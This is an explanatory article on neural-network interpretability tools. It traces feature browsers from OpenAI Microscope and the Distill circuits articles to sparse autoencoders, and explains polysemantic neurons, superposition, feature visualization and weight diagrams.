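# Interpretability feature browsers from OpenAI Microscope to sparse autoencoder interfaces

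## What is a feature browser, and what does it let a reader look at?

A feature browser is a website that lets a reader inspect a neural network's internal units one by one. Each unit has its own page, which shows the images or text passages that activate it and, on many sites, some information about its effect on the rest of the network. Most of the people who build and use these sites work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by breaking the network into components and working out what each one does. OpenAI opened *Microscope*, a browser for image models, in 2020, and Anthropic released one for a small language model in 2023.

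Suppose a researcher studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, tells a colleague that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (unit 373 in layer 4b) and a window detector (unit 237 in the same layer). OpenAI used this claim to explain what its feature browser, Microscope, was for. Without a browser, the colleague has to get the same network, and he might get the wrong one because InceptionV1 exists in five versions. Then he has to run visualization code on all three units. OpenAI called this work tedious, and doing it for whole networks can take hundreds of hours of GPU time. In a feature browser, every unit has already been rendered and has its own link, so he only has to open three links. OpenAI said this reduced the time needed from minutes to seconds.

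The page for unit 447 may settle only part of the claim. Pictures of cars there support the idea that the unit detects cars, but they are not evidence that wheel and window detectors feed into it.

### Neurons, channels, tokens and logits

InceptionV1 processes an image in about ten successive layers of hundreds of neurons each, according to Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. A neuron is a small calculation that multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights the network learned in training, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The result is the neuron's activation. One neuron might have a high activation on a dog's ear, and another, in an earlier layer, on a high-contrast vertical line.

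Image networks run the same detector at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore describes a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detector. One detector across all positions is a convolutional channel. Strictly speaking, a neuron is a single cell of the cube, one detector at one position, but researchers often call the whole channel a neuron too. The name "4c:447" refers to a channel.

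A language model reads tokens instead of pixels. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and occasionally less than a character. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small Anthropic model that receives the Arabic letter ث as two tokens. After each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. An image classifier also computes logits, one per class. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes them as the evidence for each class, which a final step turns into probabilities.

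### Neurons with several meanings

One page per neuron would be enough if every neuron detected a single kind of thing, such as cars, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* described a unit in InceptionV1, number 55 in layer 4e, for which optimization produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs as the things that activate the same unit. The synthesized images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in between, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share.

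Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to unrelated kinds of input. In the standard example from language models, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons undermine the kind of claim the colleague wanted to check. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. If the wheel detector in layer 4b also responded to four unrelated things, a reader could infer little about wheels from a strong weight from it to unit 447.

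A neuron can seem to mix unrelated topics because those topics share a word. One that activates for both the "lender" and "riverside" senses of "bank", for example, may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning in models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. When a page shows unrelated topics, it therefore helps to check first whether one word recurs in all of them.

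### Superposition

The car detector also figures in the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues observed that InceptionV1 forms a clean car detector in layer 4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs instead of forming another car detector. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

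The activations of the *n* neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, which is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. In this literature, a feature is a direction in that space, meaning a fixed combination of neurons that stands for some property of the input. A single neuron is the special case where the combination contains only that neuron. The space can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have neurons. The features then interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like several others being slightly active.

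Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can benefit from representing more features than a layer has dimensions, even though the features then interfere with each other. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the most important ones that would fit and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, using directions that were not perpendicular. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference did little harm.

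*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that the same crowding has not been proven to explain polysemantic neurons in large language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic without crowding. If a set of perfectly perpendicular features is rotated relative to the neurons, every neuron responds a little to each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

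Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can come to have more than one meaning. In their example, a model has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of context, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors a neuron with two meanings.

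One way to get readable units would be to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature. The Anthropic group tried this, going as far as models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. That left the option of taking an ordinary trained model and learning the feature directions afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the larger one. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of neuron activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

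$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

The second half rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned constant offsets. Training minimizes, on average over the data,

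$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activation, which encourages the SAE to explain each token with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The directions all have length one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who worked on the method in parallel, explain that training could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

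As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the text has three features worth representing: Korean, HTTP requests and citations. Unlike real neurons after a ReLU, these neurons can go negative. Elhage and colleagues give an equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, so let the feature directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, with all offsets at zero.

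| Active in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | SAE features (Korean, HTTP, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| HTTP | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Citations | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Korean and HTTP | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic: it responds to all three features, and a reading of −0.5 could mean HTTP or citations. The SAE separates them. For HTTP alone, the encoder's sums before the ReLU are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative sums, which are pure interference, to zero. When two features are active at once, the SAE finds both at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the neurons read zero, so the SAE can't recover any of them. The method therefore depends on features rarely being active together.

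The first row shows the effect of the L1 penalty. The three directions sum to zero, so activations of 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3 would rebuild the Korean point as exactly as 1, 0 and 0. The penalty is 1.9λ for the first set and λ for the second, so training favours the second, sparser set.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary (the full set of features from one SAE) they studied most closely has 4,096 features, one of which activates on Arabic script. When they searched the neurons for anything similar, they found only one with Arabic in its top 20 examples, and it appeared in just one of them, so someone browsing neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

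An SAE can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes, so good results from an SAE don't prove superposition. Some SAE features also have more than one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36% of the features they examined blend different senses of a word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. This result concerns how few neurons a behaviour needs, and a neuron in a small circuit can still have several meanings.

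### Three questions about a unit

A reader who opens any unit's page wants to know what activates the unit, what it is built from, and how it affects later layers and the output. Cunningham and colleagues organized their case studies of SAE features around these questions, and most of the arguments that Olah and colleagues list for testing a neuron in an image model address the same questions.

Feature browsers usually show what activates a unit with dataset examples, which are real images or passages with the unit's activation marked on them. These examples can mislead on their own, because a photograph of a car also contains road and sky, and the unit may be responding to those. An image synthesized by optimization is a useful complement because everything in it is there to raise the activation. Examples can also make a unit seem to respond to more cases than it does. Cunningham and colleagues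 found a feature that activates only on apostrophes, but not on those in "I'll" and "don't", which activate other features.

The second half of the car claim is about what the unit is built from. In an image network, the evidence is in the weights. A small grid of weights, such as five by five, connects two channels, so a researcher can see where one detector excites another. Window detectors excite the car detector at the top of the grid, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. In a language model, Cunningham and colleagues traced a feature for text inside parentheses back to the features in earlier layers that cause it to activate.

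A reader can study a unit's downstream effect by looking at which later units use it, as circle detectors use curve detectors. Another method is to ablate the unit, which means setting its activation to zero, and measure how the output changes. Ablating the apostrophe feature mainly lowers the logit for "s", the token that would follow in "let's". Bricken and colleagues put particular weight on evidence about downstream effects. An SAE learns only from activations, not from their effects, so it could in principle pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. If a feature that activates on Arabic script also raises the logits of Arabic tokens, the SAE's training did not produce that agreement.

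## What did OpenAI Microscope show for each neuron?

OpenAI released Microscope in mid-April 2020. A visitor chose one of a few well-known image networks, then a layer, then a unit. The site then showed an image synthesized to activate that unit, the parts of real photographs that activated it most, and plots of its response to families of artificial test images. None of these panels showed how the unit connected to other units.

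OpenAI called the networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in great detail. VentureBeat named three of them: AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012; GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which won in 2014; and ResNet v2. The announcement gives the total as eight in its first sentence and nine further down. VentureBeat repeated nine, as did Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks*. But The Next Web (2020) counted images for eight networks on the site, though it quoted the passage with nine, and Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) also gave eight. Eight is probably right. It's easy to miscount because AlexNet seems to have appeared on the site twice, the second time as "AlexNet (Places)", a version trained on photographs of scenes.

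Microscope covered few networks, partly because each one was difficult to visualize in its own way, according to InfoQ. Within each network, however, OpenAI aimed to cover every neuron in every layer it considered significant. VentureBeat reported that the collection contained millions of images.

### From a network to a unit's page

OpenAI described the site as a microscope that the reader points at a location in a network, with a technique as the lens. Each network was a graph of nodes, roughly its layers, and each node held hundreds of units. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) gives the example of AlexNet's layer conv5_1, for which Microscope displayed the units and the training images relevant to them.

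Most techniques work at only one level. According to OpenAI's help text, the usual kind of synthesized image belongs to a unit, not to the node that contains it. DeepDream, a Google technique from 2015, instead looks for images that excite an entire layer.

The second panel on a unit's page showed dataset examples, cropped to the parts of training images that activated the unit most. The third showed what OpenAI called synthetic tuning curves, an idea borrowed from neuroscience. To make one, a researcher creates a family of test images that differ in one respect, feeds them to the network and plots how strongly the unit responds to each. For example, if the images showed a line at every possible angle, the curve for a unit that detects vertical lines would peak at vertical and be low elsewhere.

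The tuning curves included weak responses, while the other two panels covered only a unit's strongest responses. A unit that responds strongly to cars and weakly to a hundred other things would therefore look like a pure car detector in those two panels.

### How to synthesize an image for a unit

The program starts with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the network, measures the unit's activation, and calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise that activation. Then it changes all the pixels a little in those directions and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

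For example, an imaginary unit might take only two pixels, *p* and *q*, as input and have the activation 2*p* − *q*. Raising *p* raises the activation by twice as much, and raising *q* lowers it by an equal amount, so the gradient is (2, −1). If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves them to 0.7 and 0.4, which raises the activation to 1.0. In a real network the gradient changes after every step, so the program has to recompute it each time.

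For a channel, the quantity to maximize is the activation at all positions together. Let $A^{(n)}_{x,y,z}(I)$ be the activation of channel $z$ in layer $n$ at position $(x,y)$ when the network sees the image $I$. The program looks for

$$I^{*}=\arg\max_{I}\ \sum_{x,y}A^{(n)}_{x,y,z}(I)$$

by repeating the step

$$I\ \leftarrow\ I+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial I}\sum_{x,y}A^{(n)}_{x,y,z}(I)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For the car detector from the previous section, $n$ is the layer mixed4c and $z$ is 447. Other choices of objective give pictures of other parts of the network, and *Feature Visualization* lists five:

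| Part of the network | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation of one channel at one position |
| Channel | The activation of one channel at all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer |
| Class logit | The raw score for one class |
| Class probability | The probability of one class |

Optimizing for a class's logit gives better pictures than optimizing for its probability. The standard explanation is that the program can raise the probability of "dog" by making every other class less likely, without the image looking more like a dog. The article also considers that probabilities may be harder to optimize.

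If run exactly as described, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture that the network responds to very strongly. This seems to happen partly because of the way these networks shrink the image from layer to layer, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To produce a picture that a person can read, the program has to favour images with a more natural structure, which is called regularization.

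*Feature Visualization* sorts the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. The mildest penalizes fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step, but this suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step. This favors patterns that still activate the neuron after small movements, such as an ear, over noise that depends on exact alignment. The strongest method, short of using real photographs, adds a second network that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the second one.

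The article's own images rely on random transformations together with a change in how the program represents the image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adjusts the strengths of wave patterns that add up to the image, scaled so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy, and it separates colours that normally vary together. Optimization in this representation builds up much less fine noise. *Feature Visualization* doesn't write the whole recipe as one formula, but it amounts to

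$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sum_{x,y}A^{(n)}_{x,y,z}\big(T(I(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ holds the wave strengths, $I(\theta)$ is the resulting image, and $T$ is a random transformation. The program takes 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

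These settings affect what the reader sees. The new representation doesn't change which images score highest, but there are many local peaks, and the program's search path determines which one it reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the representation only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

A single picture can also be too narrow. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, ordinary optimization produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards them for being different. For each image $a$ they computed a matrix $G_a$ of which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image, with entries

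$$G_{i,j}=\sum_{x,y}A_{x,y,i}\,A_{x,y,j}$$

and then penalized similarity between the matrices of different images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

Some of the new images had no eyes, but all of them had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and one was a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. However, the extra term can put unrelated things, such as eyes, into the pictures, because it pushes them to differ. Showing dataset examples next to the synthesized image, as Microscope did, is a simpler precaution.

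OpenAI generated all of Microscope's visualizations with Lucid, an open-source library developed from the code for *Feature Visualization*. Lucid provides objectives, transformations and image representations that researchers can recombine. Its developers describe it in its tutorial as a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream.

### Forerunners from 2015 to 2018

Researchers had been able to look at units this way for some years. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced two open-source tools, known together as the Deep Visualization Toolbox. One displayed the activations in every layer while the network processed an image or a live webcam stream, and the other synthesized images with regularized optimization. Users could test a guess immediately by holding something up to the webcam and watching which units responded. Microscope's pages held only pictures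 made in advance, so a reader who suspected that the car detector would also respond to a pram could not check. The toolbox, however, had no page to link to, because each user had to install and run it.

The 2017 paper *Feature Visualization* came close to a browser, with an appendix that showed a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet. Ludwig Schubert, who built the appendix, was later one of Microscope's three main contributors. Microscope extended these pictures from one network to eight and added the other panels.

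In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used synthesized images to show which neurons were active at a given spot in a photograph, in order of activation. It called this a semantic dictionary because pictures replaced meaningless index numbers. It also argued for using pictures rather than words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would erase those differences. Other detectors might respond to something that has no short name, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water.

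The same article warned against showing everything, because even the hundreds of channels in a layer could overwhelm a reader. It proposed merging them into a small number of groups for each photograph. Microscope took the opposite approach two years later. Someone who wants to know why a network took one photograph for a Labrador needs a short list of causes, but a reference work has to include whichever unit a reader looks up. Microscope's completeness was little help to a reader who had no particular unit in mind.

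### Why OpenAI published every unit

The first of OpenAI's three reasons for the site was speed, which changed what researchers found. OpenAI's example is the high-low frequency detectors, units that respond where fine texture on one side meets a smoother area on the other. Nobody had expected them, and OpenAI called the quick feedback loop essential to finding them. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, not a measurement, but it's plausible that people look at more units when looking takes less time.

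The second reason was that every unit had a link. A link identifies the unit a claim is about and gives outsiders something to compare their results with. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* checked a short home-made program by setting the program's picture of one unit beside Microscope's picture of the same unit. The two were clearly similar but not identical, as one would expect from a method with so many settings.

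Third, interpretability needs little computing power compared with most research on neural networks, and OpenAI wanted to keep it that way by sharing images it had already rendered. It encouraged others to reuse them, and VentureBeat reported that they were under a Creative Commons licence. OpenAI thought the site would be most valuable as "persistent, shared" material for comparing these networks over the long term, and it hoped neuroscientists would use it too.

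Complete coverage also helps readers judge whether the units shown in a paper are typical. A paper about a network may include only the few units that support its argument, but if every unit is online, readers can look at the neighbouring units too.

A reader could use these links to check the claims about the car detector, 4c:447. Its page should show a synthesized image containing parts of cars, and dataset examples that are cars. If the examples also included many buses and trains, "vehicle detector" would be the better name. The reader could then open the pages for the supposed wheel and window detectors. The wheel detector's examples should be wheels on all sorts of vehicles. If they included plates and clocks, the unit would detect circles in general, and the claim would need rewording. Similarly, the supposed window detector might respond to any dark rectangle.

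Even if all three pages pass, the connections between the units remain untested. Cars have wheels, so the wheel and car detectors would often be active on the same photographs even if they weren't connected. The weights that could show whether they are connected were on separate pages, one for 4c:447 and another for 4b:237, which Olah and colleagues had published a month earlier.

### The CLIP additions of 2021

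In March 2021 OpenAI added a different kind of network, CLIP, to Microscope. CLIP is a general-purpose vision system that learned from images paired with text, and many of its neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI published synthesized images, dataset examples and a new panel, text feature visualizations, for every neuron in a version called RN50x4. The text panel suited these neurons because they respond to words as well as images. Neuron 1330, for instance, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to fire.

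OpenAI judged most neurons in RN50x4 readily interpretable. It also found some unwelcome associations. A "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism, and another neuron fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI thought tools like these might help practitioners discover such associations before they cause harm. A complete catalogue is more useful for this than a selection, because nobody knows in advance which neurons to select.

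The CLIP work also showed that a browser could have a page for every neuron and still have no page for something the network can recognise. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The information didn't seem to split neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They believed it was represented as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

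### What remains of Microscope

When OpenAI launched the site, it planned to add more networks and techniques within months. It added CLIP eleven months later. In August 2026, OpenAI's announcement still linked to the site, but its pages may no longer load or be maintained.

The index Ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's code repository, created in January 2018, as archived (read-only) and dates its last change to February 2023. Lucid never moved to the second version of TensorFlow, the Google software it runs on. Lucid's developers warned users that it was research code, maintained by volunteers and offered without guarantees. The method is easy enough to reimplement, but anyone who wants to regenerate Microscope's pictures with the original code has to get an old version of TensorFlow running first.

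At the end of July 2026, Akanksha Devkar published the data for the Inception V1 Microscope, a recreation of OpenAI Microscope, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, datasets and small web applications. It covers 5,804 neurons of InceptionV1. Each neuron's page has a large synthesized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most, in order of activation. Each photograph appears twice, once in full and once cropped to the region most responsible for the activation. The dataset has about 63,800 rows, which matches one synthesized image and ten photographs per neuron.

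Devkar's version has neither tuning curves nor DeepDream images, so everything it shows comes from the top of a neuron's activation range. It does include a caution next to the pictures that they are "interpretability evidence, not definitive semantic labels for neurons".

Other projects have rebuilt different parts of Microscope. Youngjin Shin's playground, which shares its title with the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, shows synthesized images for more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units and lets the reader switch between objectives such as channel, layer and class logit. Hugging Face's *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* contains images made with Lucid for 2,560 neurons of CLIP's RN50x4 model, along with up to 100 ImageNet photographs for each neuron. Each photograph's filename gives its rank and the neuron's exact activation.

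## How did the Distill circuits articles show connections between neurons?

Five weeks before OpenAI released Microscope, Olah and colleagues opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill, an online journal that experimented with new forms of scientific publishing. They planned to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1 does and how it connects to the others. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which the organizers thought a group effort could still manage. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them. Most of the articles cover a single circuit or a small group of similar neurons, an unusually narrow subject for a machine-learning paper. Distill also invited critical commentary from neighbouring fields, and authors and readers talked in an open Slack channel that had more than 600 members by January 2021.

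The articles are web pages with many interactive figures. In the first article, pictures of neurons link to pages of weights in the Weight Explorer. The opening figure links to the three units from OpenAI's car example and to a fourth, unit 491 in layer 4b, which OpenAI's one-sentence description leaves out.

The Weight Explorer stayed separate from Microscope. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected Microscope to show weights "soon". But in *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda still sent readers who wanted to see an image model's weights to the Weight Explorer, which he called "somewhat janky".

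### How to read a grid of weights

The grid of weights between two channels has one weight for each position relative to the later neuron. Before the ReLU, that neuron's value is

$$z=b+\sum_i\sum_{u,v}w^{(i)}_{u,v}\,a^{(i)}_{u,v}$$

where $a^{(i)}_{u,v}$ is the activation of earlier channel $i$ at position $(u,v)$, $w^{(i)}_{u,v}$ is the weight there, and $b$ is a constant offset. A positive weight means that activity at that position excites the later neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

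The thread's main example is the curve detectors in layer 3b, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The layer before, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors. In the grid of weights connecting an early detector to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. Olah and colleagues interpret this as detecting a long curve by testing for a short "tangent curve" with the right slant at each point along it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve that the early detector matches better.

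The pattern also rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. Random weights would be unlikely to do this, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as something people see in noise.

### Fifty neighbours on either side

The second article in the thread surveys InceptionV1's first five layers. Its diagrams show selected neurons, each with the few units in the preceding layer that have the strongest weights to it. Strength here is the L2 norm of the grid of weights between two units, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights are squared, strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation. For example, a grid containing only the weights 3 and −4 has a norm of 5, although its weights add up to −1.

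In the Distill circuits articles, every neuron's picture is clickable. Clicking one shows the neuron's weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. The articles recommended this "unbiased view of the weights" to anyone worried that the examples were cherry-picked.

The black-and-white detectors in layer 3a show what a reader could learn this way. If a unit's dataset examples were mostly grey photographs, it might respond to fog, old portraits or low contrast. In the detector's incoming weights, however, almost all of the large values are negative, and they come from colour detectors. The authors summarize the unit as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). A toy version with three colour inputs is

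$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-c_1-c_2-c_3)$$

which gives 1 if there is no colour and 0 as soon as any one input reaches 1. The offset of 1 matters, because a unit with only inhibitory inputs could otherwise never become active. The small-circle detectors in the same layer work in the opposite way: earlier curve detectors and a more primitive circle detector excite them.

The display addresses the worry about selection, since the same rule chooses the neighbours for every neuron, but it doesn't address small weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe a long tail of small weights that soon becomes impractical to look at. They don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on this tail, but suspect it could be important because polysemantic neurons exist.

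### Pictures as variable names

All these diagrams need a way to refer to neurons. Index numbers are precise, but nobody can remember hundreds of them, so the tour uses each neuron's synthesized image instead. It compares these images to variable names in a program, because they replace arbitrary numbers with more meaningful symbols.

*Visualizing Weights* extends the comparison by likening a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its neurons to the places where the program stores values. Someone who reverse-engineers the program has the instructions but not the programmer's names for the stored values. Working out what the program does involves naming those values one by one. For neurons, synthesized images supply the names automatically.

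The tour includes an explicit disclaimer that the image may not capture all of a neuron's behaviour. A variable called `customer_age` probably holds an age, but a programmer has to read the code that sets it to be certain, because it might hold the number of years since the customer opened an account. Similarly, a picture of a curve makes a weight diagram readable but doesn't prove that the neuron is a curve detector. A misleading picture makes every diagram that contains it misleading. For example, if the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 were shown with a picture of only a cat, a connection that carries information about cars would seem to be about cats.

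### Families sorted by hand

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one kind of edge at a dozen orientations. Families leave a reader with less to learn, because someone who understands one curve detector mostly understands the others. They also make it possible to show connections more compactly. *Visualizing Weights* puts two families along the sides of a table, with a grid of weights in every cell.

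The project began when Chris Olah resolved to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. The team judged neurons by their synthesized images, their dataset examples, and the weights going in and out. Some neurons later got whole articles, but many got only a few minutes of attention. The team calls the families they sorted neurons into ad hoc. They suspect that some are real, but that others are just convenient groupings or ones they have little confidence in. Many units in layer 3b didn't fit any family because they seemed partway to detecting some part of an animal's body but still responded to much else. The team published the whole classification as JSON files, one per layer, so other researchers could load it into their own programs or dispute it neuron by neuron.

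The circuits articles defend sorting neurons into families without a theory by noting that the periodic table and the taxonomy of species came before the explanations for them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but many classifications were never explained by a theory. The articles leave open whether the families reflect real clusters or are only convenient for people.

An automatic alternative already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled units by comparing them with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It marks the regions above that level and measures their overlap with each concept across the whole collection:

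$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

If the overlap is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. When several concepts pass, the unit gets the highest-scoring label.

The tour compares its own categories with these labels in layer 3b. Units it categorizes as curve, boundary or eye detectors often weakly matched some object that a layer so close to the input was unlikely to detect. The program matched unit 372 most closely with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

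Suppose the unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the cats in the collection cover 4,000, and 300 pixels are in both. The overlap is 300 / 4,700, or about 0.06, which is enough for the label "cat". A "whisker" label covering 400 pixels, of which the unit marked 250, would score 250 / 1,150, or about 0.22, and would be chosen instead, but only if somebody had labelled whiskers. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. They also merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top", so the collection could not have distinguished left-pointing whiskers from right-pointing ones. In most of the families in the tour, the members differ by orientation, which this merging removes.

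The automatic labels also did worst in early layers when Bau and colleagues, who invented them, tested them. They showed people highlighted image patches for units of AlexNet and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the human-written descriptions in the same layers. The tour includes no comparable test of its families. The whisker case shows a limit of a fixed vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how often the hand-made categories are right.

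Bau and colleagues found some support for studying individual neurons. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, preserving all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If any direction were as meaningful as any neuron, the number should have stayed about the same.

### One neuron across its whole range

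*Curve Detectors* examines ten neurons in far more detail than the tour could, and much of it concerns one, 3b:379. The article aims to persuade people who doubt that neurons detect anything nameable. It splits the claim that a neuron detects curves into parts that need different evidence.

Causality means that neuron 3b:379 responds to curves and not to something that often accompanies them. The dataset images that activate it most include many clocks, so someone looking at them might take it for a clock detector. The synthesized images contain only curves, even when the researchers force them to differ from one another. For individual photographs, the researchers used attribution. The neuron's value before the ReLU is a sum of weights times activations, so each product is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one position. The researchers synthesized an image from these contributions,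 and readers can click to switch between the photographs and the resulting pictures. The picture for a clock shows only the curve of its rim.

**Generality** means that the neurons respond to many kinds of curves. To test this, the authors drew their own curves with different orientations and radii and displayed the responses as a heatmap. The best drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Colour and fill made little difference, and responses grew as the authors gradually rounded a sharp angle into a curve. But the heatmaps also show that barely visible changes in a drawing can shift the activation by several standard deviations, which the authors describe as fragile.

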